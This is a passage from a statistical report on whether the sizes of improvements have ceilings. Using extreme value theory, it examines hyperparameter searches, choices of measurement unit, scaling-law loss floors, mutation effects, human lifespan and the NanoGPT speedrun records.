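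Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the bound was known without an experiment. The bunching of scores near the best one is more informative, but only one of the four collections, TabRepo, used random search. The other three used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try. Its draws aren't independent, and their scores would tend to bunch near the best one even if good settings were rare. In one of these three collections, the distribution of scores changed noticeably during the search.

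A small exponent α would produce bunching near the ceiling, but a left-skewed distribution can still have a larger α. For example, the beta distribution with a = 8 and b = 2 is left-skewed and has α = 2.

Rezaei Balef and colleagues go further and state a lemma about the tail. For any bounded distribution with a continuous tail, it says, there are constants L and U such that

L·g ≤ P(gap ≤ g) ≤ U·g

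for every gap g within the range of the distribution. The tail would then always lie between two straight lines. Substituting C·g^α for the probability near the ceiling and dividing by g gives

L ≤ C·g^(α−1) ≤ U.

If α = 1, the middle term is C, and both lines are useful bounds. If α is above 1, the middle term shrinks to zero at the ceiling, so L has to be zero and the lower line shows only that a probability can't be negative. If α is below 1, the middle term grows without limit, so no finite U exists and the lemma is false. The proof sets U equal to the largest value of the probability density, but the density has no largest value in this case. Without noise, the DeBERTa searches would be a counterexample, since their estimated α is 1/2.

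One of the paper's illustrations shows the difficulty with larger exponents. It uses a distribution with P(gap ≤ g) = g², so α = 2, and gives L as 0.1, but the calculation covers only gaps from 0.1 to 0.9. At a gap of 0.001, the ratio of the probability to the gap is 0.001, and it keeps falling towards zero as the gap shrinks.

The measurements on real tasks have a similar limitation. In most cases L was above 1 and U was below 10, which is compatible with α = 1 but can't rule out an exponent twice as large. The researchers measured these slopes only between the 1% and 99% points of each distribution, which leaves out the best 1% of scores. A beta distribution with a = 20 and b = 2 has an α of 2, but it would have passed the same test because its slopes over that range run from about 1.4 to 6.4.

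*The Max K-Armed Bandit* (David and Shimkin, 2015), an earlier paper on the same bandit problem, avoids this difficulty by assuming only that P(gap ≤ g) is at least some known function of g near the ceiling. Its main example is A·g^β, where A and β are constants, and a straight line is the special case β = 1. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of draws its method needs to get within g of the best ceiling grows no faster than 1/(A·g^β), so the bound shows how many more draws a thin tail may require. However, the method requires knowing A and β before the search begins.

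The straight-line assumption still led to a method that works well. Rezaei Balef and colleagues designed MaxUCB, which favours a model class if its best score so far is high or if it has had few tries. Compared with random search over all the model classes at once, MaxUCB did better on 186 of the 200 TabRepo tasks, tied on 4 and did worse on 10. This is some indirect evidence that draws near the ceiling are common in these pools, because otherwise a short search would reveal little about how good each model class could get.

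### Settings and ideas

All of these experiments sample settings for existing methods. Before the first run, somebody had invented the network, decided which hyperparameters to vary and chosen ranges likely to contain good values. Research ideas don't come with a list of numbers to vary. Nobody knows how many effective dimensions a space of ideas would have, or whether results vary smoothly enough across it to form a bowl. The values α = 1/2 and α = 1 therefore describe tuning, and the exponent for new ideas could be very different.

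Even for a known network, the ceiling depends on the training recipe. In 512 runs, the best accuracy that Lourie and colleagues got from ConvNext Tiny on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was 74.9%. The network's inventors had reached 82.1%. Lourie and colleagues used a recipe they had designed for ResNet18, which did not train the larger network for long enough. Their results still followed the predicted curve closely, but the curve was levelling off about seven percentage points below the accuracy the inventors had reached.

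## Does the answer depend on the unit in which progress is measured?

A program that gets 99% of its answers right gets 99 right for every one it gets wrong. The percentage can't go above 100, but the ratio of right to wrong answers has no upper limit. Both measure the same performance, so changing the unit can remove a ceiling or create one.

### The same draws in three domains

Let X be the accuracy of one draw, with a ceiling of 1 and tail exponent α, so that P(1 − X ≤ g) is about C·g^α near the ceiling. Measured in accuracy, the draws belong to the Weibull domain, with ξ = −1/α.

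Now measure the same draws by Y = −ln(1 − X), which rises by a fixed amount each time the error rate halves. Y exceeds y exactly when the error rate is below e^(−y), so

P(Y > y) = P(1 − X < e^(−y)) ≈ C·e^(−αy).

This is an exponential tail, so Y belongs to the Gumbel domain and ξ = 0.

Finally, take Z = 1/(1 − X), the average number of attempts per failure. Z exceeds z exactly when the error rate is below 1/z, so

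P(Z > z) = P(1 − X < 1/z) ≈ C·z^(−α).

This is a power-law tail, so Z belongs to the Fréchet domain and ξ = 1/α.

The link between the last two units is well known. Lo (2017) states in *Weak Convergence (IIA)* that taking logarithms moves any distribution in the Fréchet domain to the Gumbel domain. Angeletti, Bertin and Abry (2011) use the reverse relation in *Renormalization flow for extreme value statistics of random variables*, where exponentiating turns the Gumbel shape into the Fréchet shape.

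Two more familiar units behave like Y and Z near the ceiling. The log-odds, ln(X/(1 − X)), almost equal Y when X is close to 1, and the number of successes per failure is Z − 1.

| Accuracy | Points gained | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds | Successes per failure | Gain in successes per failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | – | 2.20 | – | 9 | – |
| 99% | 9 | 4.60 | 2.40 | 99 | 90 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 6.91 | 2.31 | 999 | 900 |

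An increase in success rate from 99% to 99.9% is a tenth as large as an increase from 90% to 99% when measured in percentage points, about the same size in log-odds, and ten times as large in successes per failure.

Chess players already use units of all three kinds. A win rate can't exceed 100%. Elo ratings are the logarithm of a quantity called Bradley–Terry strength (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*). If there are no draws, a player with strength 9 beats a player with strength 1 in nine games out of ten. Against a fixed opponent, strength is therefore proportional to wins per loss, and it can keep growing long after the win rate is indistinguishable from 100%.

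Changing the unit can turn a finite average into an infinite one. If the accuracy of draws is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average accuracy is one half, but the average number of successes per failure is infinite because of rare draws with almost no errors.

These results hold only if the ceiling is exactly 100%, where the new units become infinite. Many pools have a lower ceiling. The ConvNext Tiny searches, for example, levelled off at about 75% accuracy, which is three successes per failure, or log-odds of 1.1. The ceiling is then finite in all three units, and α is the same in each.

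### What a change of unit can alter

A linear change of unit, such as from fractions to percentages, doesn't alter the domain or the exponent. A smooth nonlinear change also preserves both if its slope at the ceiling is finite and non-zero, because it is nearly linear near the ceiling. If the slope there is zero, the ceiling stays but the exponent can change. For instance, squaring the gap halves α, which is why the squared errors in Halder and Pehlevan's model had α = 1/2. Replacing a gap of g with 1/ln(1/g) also keeps a ceiling, but it moves the draws to the Gumbel domain.

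With limited data, even a harmless change of unit can give a different answer. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, analysed 33 years of wave measurements from the North Sea. Engineers care about both wave height and the drag force on a platform, which is proportional to the height squared. The estimate of ξ was −0.12 for height, which implies a ceiling, and +0.11 for height squared, which implies none. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The estimated height of the wave to expect once in a century also differed, at 14.7 metres from the heights and 16.3 metres from the squares.

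The two conclusions can't both be right, because if height has a limit, so does its square. Wadsworth and colleagues prove that raising positive draws to a fixed positive power leaves the limiting ξ unchanged if it is zero or negative. But the estimate from finite data shifts by an amount that depends on how much the largest values vary relative to their size. In the wave data, the shift was about 0.23, enough to change the estimate's sign.

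A suitable choice of unit can give draws from a known continuous distribution any shape. Lo uses the standard result that any random draw can be written as an increasing function of a uniform one. All continuous draws are uniform when measured by their percentile in the pool. The shape of a tail therefore depends on both the pool and the unit, and the result of a statistical test for the sign of ξ applies only to the unit in which the data are measured.

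Switching to another unit that preserves the order of results can change the sign of ξ and the relative size of jumps. It doesn't change which design is best, which draws are records, or how many attempts it takes to reach a given level of performance.

The size of a discontinuity, measured in years, can change too. Suppose a field's error rate falls steadily from 20% to 10% over ten years, and then a new method cuts it to 1% at once.

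- Accuracy had been rising by one point a year, so the nine-point jump is worth 9 years.
- Log-odds had risen by 0.81 in ten years and now jump by 2.40, which is worth about 30 years.
- Successes per failure had risen from 4 to 9 in ten years and now jump to 99, which is worth 180 years.

By AI Impacts' thresholds, this one advance is too small to count in the first unit, moderate in the second and large in the third.

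### The floor under training loss

Language models are a practical example. During training, a model predicts the next piece of text, and its loss measures how little probability it gave to what actually came next. Several continuations are often reasonable, so no model can predict text perfectly, and the loss has a floor above zero. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies this floor with the entropy of the task, which is the loss of the best possible predictor.

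Researchers often describe the loss with a scaling law,

loss = E + A·C^(−b),

where E is the floor, C is now the compute used in training (the number of arithmetic operations), and A and b are constants. However much compute a lab uses, the loss stays above E. Solving for compute gives

C = (A/(loss − E))^(1/b),

which grows without limit as the loss approaches E. Halving the remaining distance takes 2^(1/b) times the compute. With b = 0.1 that is 2^10, or about 1,000 times, and halving it again takes another factor of 1,000. Each halving reduces the loss by half as much as the one before, but in compute they are all worth the same factor.

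Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted this law with b = 1/6, a value they derived from theory. They found a floor of 1.76 and A = 1,710 for the models in Chinchilla, a scaling study, and a floor of 1.52 for Farseer, an independent family of models. With b = 1/6, halving the distance to the floor takes 64 times the compute. Fogelson and colleagues used a slightly smaller exponent for Chinchilla and put the factor at about 90.

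With the Chinchilla values from Liu and Gore, 10^21 operations give a loss of 2.30. A thousand times as much compute lowers it to 1.93, and another thousandfold increase lowers it only to 1.81. The last two figures are extrapolated well beyond the range of the fitted data.

Measuring progress in equivalent compute instead of loss has a large effect on the tail. If the losses of a set of designs approach E with exponent α, the equivalent compute has a power-law tail with exponent α·b. With α = 1 and b = 1/6, that tail is far heavier than the Cauchy distribution's. But a search that only tunes one small network can't reach E. Suppose its best possible loss is 2.30 and the current setting gives 2.40. The remaining improvement is then equivalent to multiplying compute by at most about 2.8, so it is still bounded in the new unit.

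The value of the floor is also hard to measure. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving the floor term E out of a fit to the Pythia language models changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. Including it can also mislead. *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) simulated error curves that have no floor and fitted them with the usual formula. Depending on the curve's shape, the fit attributed from about 1% to 98% of the error to a nonexistent floor. In fits to 117 published curves, the median share of error attributed to a floor was 96%, but a curve without a floor could also have produced that result. Information theory guarantees that the loss on real text has a floor, but a good fit doesn't establish its value.

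### Which unit counts?

Fogelson and colleagues ask whether developers with small, fixed budgets will catch up with companies whose spending grows exponentially. They assume that everyone benefits from better hardware and algorithms. They prove that the gap eventually closes on any bounded measure that never falls as compute grows, whereas on many unbounded measures it never closes. The choice of unit could therefore affect policy, for example by changing whether restricting a rival's access to chips seems to give a lasting advantage or only to delay the rival.

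Two software engineers illustrate the choice of unit. One checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants each stretch of work to be correct, so a better model helps little once the success rate is near 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish with acceptable reliability. If each step fails independently with probability ε, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps, which is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 693 at 0.1%. For the second engineer, the useful measure is task length, which is proportional to the average number of steps per failure and has no ceiling.

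A score can also improve while the practical effects get worse. A test may show that a more capable model misbehaves less often, but if it does more damage each time, the expected harm may still rise.

Some people conclude that the choice of unit is arbitrary. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares two popular charts. One uses an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, and progress on it looks like a straight line. The other uses time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long people need. On that chart progress looks explosive. According to the essay, if time horizon were the true unit, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would exceed all previous progress in AI combined.

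One argument for the index is that it lets researchers compare models across easy and hard tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models each benchmark score as an S-shaped function of a single capability scale, so equal steps in capability produce equal changes in the log-odds of that benchmark's score. This doesn't show that equal steps in capability are equally useful.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to choosing the unit afterwards. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he accepts that progress may look gradual in hindsight to someone who knows which metric to plot, but says it need not look that way as it happens. His point about hindsight is mathematically correct. If a technology leaps from 600 units to 800, an analyst can choose a new unit that makes the leap as small as they like, though never zero.

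When AI Impacts assumed that earlier progress was linear or exponential, it counted eleven discontinuities equal to 10 to 100 years of progress in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, and six in their displacement. It counted none when it assumed a hyperbolic trend, which becomes a straight line when plotted as one divided by size.

The best reply is that the unit should follow from the question and be chosen before anyone looks at the data. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes choosing "measures of natural interest" that a new technology might be expected to improve, which rules out a unit invented to make a jump disappear. But the choice also depended on which data the group could find, and the group still had to decide whether to treat past progress as linear or exponential.

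The unit that is easiest to measure can be a poor choice for forecasting. A commenter in the discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* complains that forecasters extrapolate a language model's prediction error because it is easy to measure, although nobody can say at what value a model would be able to hack computers. Questions like that depend on when a model crosses a threshold. The date of the crossing is the same in every unit, but a smooth curve of prediction error doesn't show it in advance.

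Comparing quality with time or compute also requires deciding how much quality a given amount of either is worth. Ignatov found that one rule currently used to choose between models gave a different result on 94 of 96 published quality–cost curves after a change of units, such as from seconds to milliseconds. A linear change like this can't alter the ranking by speed or by quality alone. It affects the result only because the rule contains a hidden assumption about how much quality the time or compute is worth.

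Some findings appear on several measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four metrics, relative to a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onward. One of the three was the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Exponential growth is a straight line on that scale, so exponential growth alone can't explain the acceleration.

Pass/fail scores can make smooth improvement look sudden, because they count near misses and complete failures the same. If an answer needs 20 correct symbols in a row, raising the accuracy per symbol from 90% to 99% raises the share of fully correct answers from 12% to 82%. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested whether this explained the sharp differences between copies of a small model trained on addition from different random starting points. It replaced the pass/fail score with a continuous one, the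 largest loss on any single symbol. The copies still fell into separate clusters, so pass/fail scoring alone had not caused the differences.

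## How can data show whether a distribution has a ceiling?

Once researchers have chosen a unit, they can look for a ceiling in the results. The best draw so far gives only a lower bound on the ceiling. The other high draws give more information, because draws thin out in a characteristic way near a ceiling. The standard method fits a curve to the high draws and extends it to the point where the probability of a better draw reaches zero.

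### Fitting the tail

The method has four steps.

1. Choose a threshold u, high enough that only the tail lies above it, and drop every draw below it.
2. Subtract u from each remaining draw to get its excess, y.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. This distribution has two parameters, a scale σ and the extreme value index ξ.
4. If the estimate of ξ is negative, compute the ceiling from σ and ξ.

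The generalized Pareto distribution gives the chance that a draw above the threshold beats it by more than y:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0.

When ξ is negative, this chance reaches zero at y = −σ/ξ, so

**ceiling = u − σ/ξ.**

For a tail with a ceiling, the formula follows from the rule that P(gap ≤ g) is about C·g^α. Let D be the distance from the threshold to the ceiling. A draw beats the threshold by more than y if its gap is smaller than D − y, so among draws above the threshold the chance is

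C·(D − y)^α / (C·D^α) = (1 − y/D)^α.

Setting ξ = −1/α and σ = D/α turns this into the generalized Pareto formula. In the mid-1970s James Pickands, Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan proved that the same family describes the tails of distributions in the Gumbel and Fréchet domains, if the threshold is high enough. Researchers can therefore fit one formula and use the estimate of ξ to identify the domain. They usually fit it by maximum likelihood, choosing the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable.

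A simpler check uses the mean excess, the average amount by which draws above a threshold exceed it. For a generalized Pareto tail with ξ below 1, the mean excess equals σ/(1 − ξ). Raising the threshold by v leaves ξ unchanged and changes σ to σ + ξv, so a plot of the mean excess against the threshold is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The line falls to zero at the ceiling when ξ is negative, stays flat when ξ is zero and rises when ξ is positive.

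| Distribution of one draw | ξ | Mean excess above the top 10% mark | Above the top 1% mark | Above the top 0.1% mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Normal with standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power law, P(draw > x) = x^(−3) | 1/3 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 5 |

This check can wrongly suggest a ceiling. The normal distribution has no ceiling, but its mean excess keeps falling because its tail becomes exponential only very far out.

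Suppose training runs that score above 70% on some test exceed 70% by 3 points on average, and runs that score above 75% exceed 75% by 2 points on average. The mean excess falls by one point as the threshold rises by five, so a straight line through these values reaches zero at 85%. Its slope of −1/5 gives ξ = −0.25, or α = 4.

When a field makes independent draws from one pool, the mean excess above the current record is also the average amount by which the next record will beat it. John and Seetharaman (2016), in *Exploiting the Adaptation Dynamics to Predict the Distribution of Beneficial Fitness Effects*, found a similar pattern in simulated populations of 10,000 microbes. As fitness rose, the gain from one dominant variant to the next shrank when ξ was negative, stayed nearly constant when it was zero and grew when it was positive. This held even when many mutants competed at once.

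### How many draws does it take?

If k draws lie above the threshold, the standard error of the estimated ξ is about

**(1 + ξ)/√k, provided that ξ is above −1/2.**

With 60 draws above the threshold and an estimate of −0.2, the standard error is 0.8/√60, or about 0.10, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0. The estimate suggests a ceiling, but an exponential tail is still barely compatible with the data.

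Weak ceilings need far more data to detect. When ξ is really zero, the standard error is 1/√k, so an estimate of −0.1 differs significantly from zero only if 1.96/√k is below 0.1, which takes roughly 400 draws above the threshold. With 400 draws, a study of a pool with ξ = −0.1 (α = 10) has only about an even chance of finding a significant result. An 80% chance takes about 740 draws, which means almost 15,000 attempts if the threshold keeps the top 5%. Halving ξ roughly quadruples the draws and attempts needed.

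The estimated ceiling is even less certain than ξ. It lies α + 1 mean excesses above the threshold, which is 6 when ξ = −0.2 and 3.5 when ξ = −0.4, and there is no ceiling when ξ = 0. The best of 60 draws would typically be about 3.6 mean excesses above the threshold, so the data in this example show little more than that any ceiling is above the best result.

Strong ceilings are much easier to find. When ξ is below −1/2, α is below 2, and the best of k draws approaches the ceiling faster than 1/√k. The best draw is then a good estimate of the ceiling. Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário (2014), in *A general estimator for the right endpoint*, note that in this range the best draw performs about as well as a standard estimator. The tuning experiments described earlier had α of 1/2 or 1, so ξ was −2 or −1. For ξ below −1, maximum likelihood fails because the fitted probability density becomes infinite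 if the ceiling is placed at the best draw. Researchers usually restrict the estimate of ξ to −1 or above.

Fraga Alves and Neves point out that, for weaker ceilings, some standard estimators can even give a value below the best draw in the data. Their own estimator can't, because it adds to the best draw a weighted average of how far the draws ranked up to 2k lie below the draw ranked k + 1. It doesn't need an estimate of ξ, but it gives a finite answer even for a sample from a distribution without a ceiling, so researchers need to test for a ceiling separately.

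Fraga Alves and colleagues built such a test from the same estimator. The test divides the distance from the draw ranked k + 1 up to the estimated ceiling by the distance from that draw down to the one ranked 2k + 1. When k = 100, this ratio averages about 8 for an exponential tail but about 1.4 for uniform draws, whose highest values lie close together. An unusually high ratio points to a heavy tail.

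### Beneficial mutations

Evolutionary biologists have used these methods to study how much a single mutation can improve an organism. In this report's terms, each beneficial mutation is a step draw. John Gillespie argued in the 1980s that beneficial mutations are so rare that their effects must come from the extreme tail of the distribution of all mutations. Theorists then mostly assumed that this tail was exponential.

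Beisel, Rokyta and colleagues (2007), in *Testing the Extreme Value Domain of Attraction*, designed a test of that assumption. The test fits the data twice, once with ξ fixed at zero (the exponential case) and once with ξ free, and measures how much better the free fit is. It then simulates many exponential samples of the same size to see how often chance alone produces an improvement that large. With only 10 mutations, the test rejected the exponential for about 60% of simulated samples from a uniform distribution. It was much worse at detecting heavy tails. Even with ξ = 1, it rejected the exponential for only 20% of samples of 10, and it needed about 50 mutations for adequate power.

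More replicates of the same experiment don't help much, because they mostly yield the same mutations. Beisel and colleagues propose combining different experiments instead, letting each have its own σ and ξ. They calculate that ten experiments with 10 mutations each provide about as much information as one experiment with 73.

In *The Distribution of Fitness Effects of Beneficial Mutations in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, MacLean and Buckling (2009) applied the test to a bacterium that can become resistant to the antibiotic rifampicin. They grew 480 cultures without the drug, so that selection could not favour the best mutants in advance, and then spread samples on plates containing rifampicin. They took 80 resistant colonies, which carried only 15 distinct mutations, and measured how fast each mutant grew at four doses of the drug.

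At the two lowest doses, nine of the mutations were beneficial, and the test did not reject the exponential (P = 0.27 and 0.36). At the higher doses, 14 and 15 were beneficial, and the test did reject it (P = 0.04 and 0.009). The low-dose results are weak evidence for an exponential tail because nine mutations are too few to rule out most alternatives, and MacLean and Buckling acknowledge the low power. The high-dose results have a physical explanation. Rifampicin binds in a small pocket of one enzyme, and most mutations that change the pocket block the drug almost completely, so large effects were common.

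Data from two viruses gave clearer evidence of a ceiling. *Beneficial Fitness Effects Are Not Exponential for Two Viruses* (Rokyta, Beisel and colleagues, 2008) analyzed 9 distinct mutations from 20 populations of a DNA virus selected for fast growth, and 16 mutations that let an RNA virus infect a new host. The test rejected the exponential distribution for both the DNA virus (P = 0.006) and the RNA virus (P < 0.001). The estimates of ξ were −1.06 (95% interval −2.64 to −0.57) for the DNA virus and −1.00 (−1.83 to −0.63) for the RNA virus.

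An index of −1 corresponds to a uniform distribution, in which large improvements are as common as small ones. In both fits, the estimated ceiling equalled the fitness of the best mutant found, so the true ceiling is probably a little higher. Rokyta and colleagues suggest that diminishing returns could cause the ceiling. For example, a mutation may greatly improve how well a virus attaches to its host, but better attachment can raise its growth rate only up to a limit.

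Schenk, Szendro and colleagues (2012) found the opposite in *Quantifying the Adaptive Potential of an Antibiotic Resistance Enzyme*. They introduced random mutations into an enzyme that protects bacteria against some antibiotics, collected 864 colonies with increased resistance to the drug cefotaxime, and identified 48 distinct beneficial mutations. Bacteria with the original enzyme withstood 0.052 micrograms of the drug per millilitre. Those with the weakest beneficial mutation withstood 0.055, and those with the strongest withstood 1.41, about 27 times the original level.

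Their estimates of ξ were mostly between 0.5 and 1, which means a heavy tail. The estimate stayed roughly constant as they dropped the weakest mutations one by one, until only 20 were left. It also stayed positive when they left out the best mutant, whose effect was far larger than the others'. They estimated that about 87 beneficial mutations exist, but the ones missing from their data mostly have small effects and so would fall below a higher threshold.

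The result depended on the measure. Converting resistance into a measure of reproductive advantage that could not exceed 1 made the estimate of ξ negative at the lowest dose, though not significantly. Many mutants were close to the maximum at that dose. At higher doses fewer were, and the heavy tail reappeared.

Across these studies, the tails were bounded, heavy or apparently exponential, so evolution has no single distribution of improvement sizes that other fields could use. The shape depends on how a change produces its benefit and on how close the benefit already is to some limit.

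### The limit of human life

The largest data sets come from research on whether human lifespan has a ceiling. Here each lifetime is a draw, and ξ determines how the risk of death changes with age. For a generalized Pareto tail, the yearly rate of death at y years above the threshold is 1/(σ + ξy). If ξ is zero, the rate is constant, and people can in principle live to any age, though very few will reach extreme ages. If ξ is negative, the rate rises without limit as age approaches the ceiling.

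*Human life is unlimited* (Rootzén and Zholud, 2017) argues that the rate is constant at extreme ages and that no limit exists. *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit* (2018) defends earlier findings of a limit. It objects that nobody can prove a rate doesn't change at all, that three other extreme value studies contradict Rootzén and Zholud, and that their data included only nine people who lived past 115. The point about proof is correct, but it doesn't establish a limit. Data can still show how low a limit could plausibly be.

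*Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) reviews the dispute and reanalyses much of the data. They conclude that the risk of death is constant after about age 109. Most of their best estimates imply no limit to lifespan, and the lower ends of their 95% intervals for the limit are around 130 years. The oldest person in the international database they used lived to 122.

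They attribute several earlier findings of a limit to thresholds that were too low. Researchers agree that the risk of death rises until at least age 105. A fit to data mostly from people who died around 100 therefore gives a negative ξ, and extrapolating that fit gives a ceiling even if the risk later levels off. In Dutch records of about 305,000 people who died at 92 or older, the estimate of ξ rose steadily with the threshold. A single generalized Pareto distribution could describe everyone above 104, but not everyone above 98 or 101.

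But samples at the highest ages are small. For England and Wales, Belzile and colleagues could reject a constant risk of death among the 510 people who lived past 108 (P = 0.006), but not among the 225 who lived past 109 (P = 0.30). The precision formula implies that 225 people give only about a 30% chance of detecting ξ = −0.1, so a very slow rise in the risk after 109 could easily have gone undetected.

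In *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan*, Robben and Kleinow (2026) used records of everyone aged 90 or over who lived in Belgium or the Netherlands between 1995 and 2022. They set the threshold at age 100, which left 22,170 people in Belgium and 26,945 in the Netherlands. They estimated ξ at −0.135 for Belgium and −0.114 for the Netherlands. The 95% intervals were about ±0.01, close to what the precision formula predicts, so both lie well below zero.

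The estimated limit had a median of about 118 years in both countries but varied between groups. For Belgian-born widows, it was 115.6 years if they lived in an institution at age 100 and 120.7 if they lived alone. Robben and Kleinow caution that people who live alone at 100 are probably healthier to begin with.

Robben and Kleinow report that the generalized Pareto distribution fits well and that results at other thresholds support this. But about 89% of the Belgians in the fitted data were last recorded at 104 or younger, ages at which everyone agrees that the risk of death is still rising. The narrow intervals reflect chance variation between samples but not the possibility that the curve changes shape at higher ages. So the study gives strong evidence that the risk of death rises after 100, but much weaker evidence that nobody can live past about 120.

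### When the fit misleads

The threshold causes the same trouble in many other fields. A normal distribution has no ceiling, but a generalized Pareto fit to part of its tail gives one. Belzile and colleagues describe a way to calculate the ξ that matches a distribution best just above a given threshold. Applied to the normal distribution, it gives these values, with thresholds and ceilings in standard deviations above the mean:

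| Threshold | Share of draws above it | Apparent ξ | Apparent ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.3% | −0.16 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.13% | −0.09 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0.003% | −0.05 | 8.4 |

With a few hundred draws above 2 standard deviations, a researcher would often find a statistically significant ceiling that doesn't exist. For the crowd in the first section, whose heights had a standard deviation of 7 cm, this ceiling would be 33 cm above average, about the height of the tallest person in a million. The false ceiling rises when the researcher raises the threshold, which is a warning sign. However, each increase leaves fewer draws, and the estimate soon becomes too uncertain to show the rise.

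A real ceiling in the Gumbel domain can look much the same. For example, the tail exp(−1/gap) has its ceiling at 1, but at a threshold of 0.9 the matching generalized Pareto distribution has ξ of about −0.2 and a ceiling at about 0.95. The fit correctly shows a ceiling but places it too low. At higher thresholds, the estimated ceiling moves towards 1 while ξ moves towards zero, so the evidence that any ceiling exists gets weaker as the estimate of its position improves.

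A heavy tail can also stop abruptly at a point beyond the data. Suppose P(draw > x) = x^(−2), except that a physical limit rules out draws above 1,000. Without the limit, only one draw in a million would exceed 1,000, so about 99% of samples of 10,000 draws look the same with or without it. The fit gives ξ = 1/2 and no ceiling. This describes the sampled range well, including its large jumps, but is wrong about the endpoint, so a positive estimate of ξ cannot prove that results can grow forever.

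The last problem is that many data sets contain only successes. The generalized Pareto fit ignores everything below its threshold, so missing failures don't affect the fit if the sample includes every result above the threshold. Beisel and colleagues use this property to deal with mutations too weak to detect. They measure each effect relative to the smallest observed effect instead of zero, which leaves one fewer data point to fit. Without this correction, their test rejected exponential distributions far too often.

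The correction fails when a result's chance of entering the sample keeps rising with its size, as may happen if researchers publish big improvements more readily than small ones. Suppose gains are exponential with a mean of 1, and the chance of publication is proportional to the gain. The true mean excess is 1 at every threshold, but among published gains it is 2 at a threshold of 0, 1.5 at 1 and 1.33 at 2. This decline wrongly suggests a ceiling. A higher threshold reduces the distortion because the chance of publication varies proportionally less among the remaining results.

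Lists of records can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a field makes uniform draws between 0 and 1, starting from a best result of 0, and somebody lists the gain from each new record. Each record halves the remaining gap on average, so the list contains a few large gains and many tiny ones. Over a long history, the expected number of gains of about size x is proportional to 1/x. The mean excess of these gains rises from 0.14 above a threshold of 0.001 to 0.29 above a threshold of 0.1, as it would for a heavy tail, and starts to fall only at a threshold of about 0.2. Someone who treated the gains as independent draws from one distribution could conclude that the pool had a heavy tail, even though it has a ceiling at 1.

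## What do records of AI improvements show about their sizes?

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. A public list has recorded improvements to the training program since May 2024. A run counts once the model's loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. Contributors can't change the text or the chips, but they can change almost everything else, including the network's design, its hyperparameters and the code that runs it. Each entry modifies the previous record's program, so the improvements are step draws.

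### Many small steps

The starting program took 45 minutes, and by April 2026, after 82 records, the time was down to about 81 seconds. The table gives the size of the steps as a percentage of the previous record's time. The rows up to record 41 come from the contest's official list, in Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024). The last row follows from totals that METR published in July 2026.

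| Records | Dates | Average step | Largest step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2–12 | June to November 2024 | 18% | 32% |
| 13–21 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 5.8% | 10.4% |
| 22–41 | May to October 2025 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 42–82 | up to April 2026 | 1.3% | below 8% |

The early steps were large mainly because contributors were catching up with what other researchers already knew. In April 2026, METR classified the first 77 records by the source of their ideas. Techniques copied from papers or software libraries cut the time by a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques by a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by a factor of 1.6. Record 12, for example, cut the time by 30% by switching to a newly released library. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention (Muon, a new rule for adjusting the network during training), but a third of the later ones were.

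The 63 records after record 19 cut the time by a further 57%. The average cut per record, s, therefore satisfies (1 − s)^63 = 0.43, so s = 1.3%. No single record in this period cut the time by more than 8%.

The amount of work per improvement also stayed about the same. METR estimates that each 1% improvement took around 16 hours of work as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes. METR found this surprising, because improvements usually take more work as the easy ones run out. The estimate is based on interviews with two leading contributors and on a language model's estimates of how long each record had taken, given the code and discussion behind it. The language model's figures were too low for the six records that METR could check, so METR multiplied all of them by 1.58.

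### Do the steps have a ceiling?

The lack of steps above 8% is weak evidence of a ceiling, because an exponential distribution, which has no ceiling, would usually give the same result. If its mean is 1.33%, the chance that one step exceeds 8% is e^(−8/1.33), or about 0.24%, so the chance that none of 63 steps does is about 86%. Even a heavy-tailed generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/2 and the same mean would produce no step above 8% about 27% of the time.

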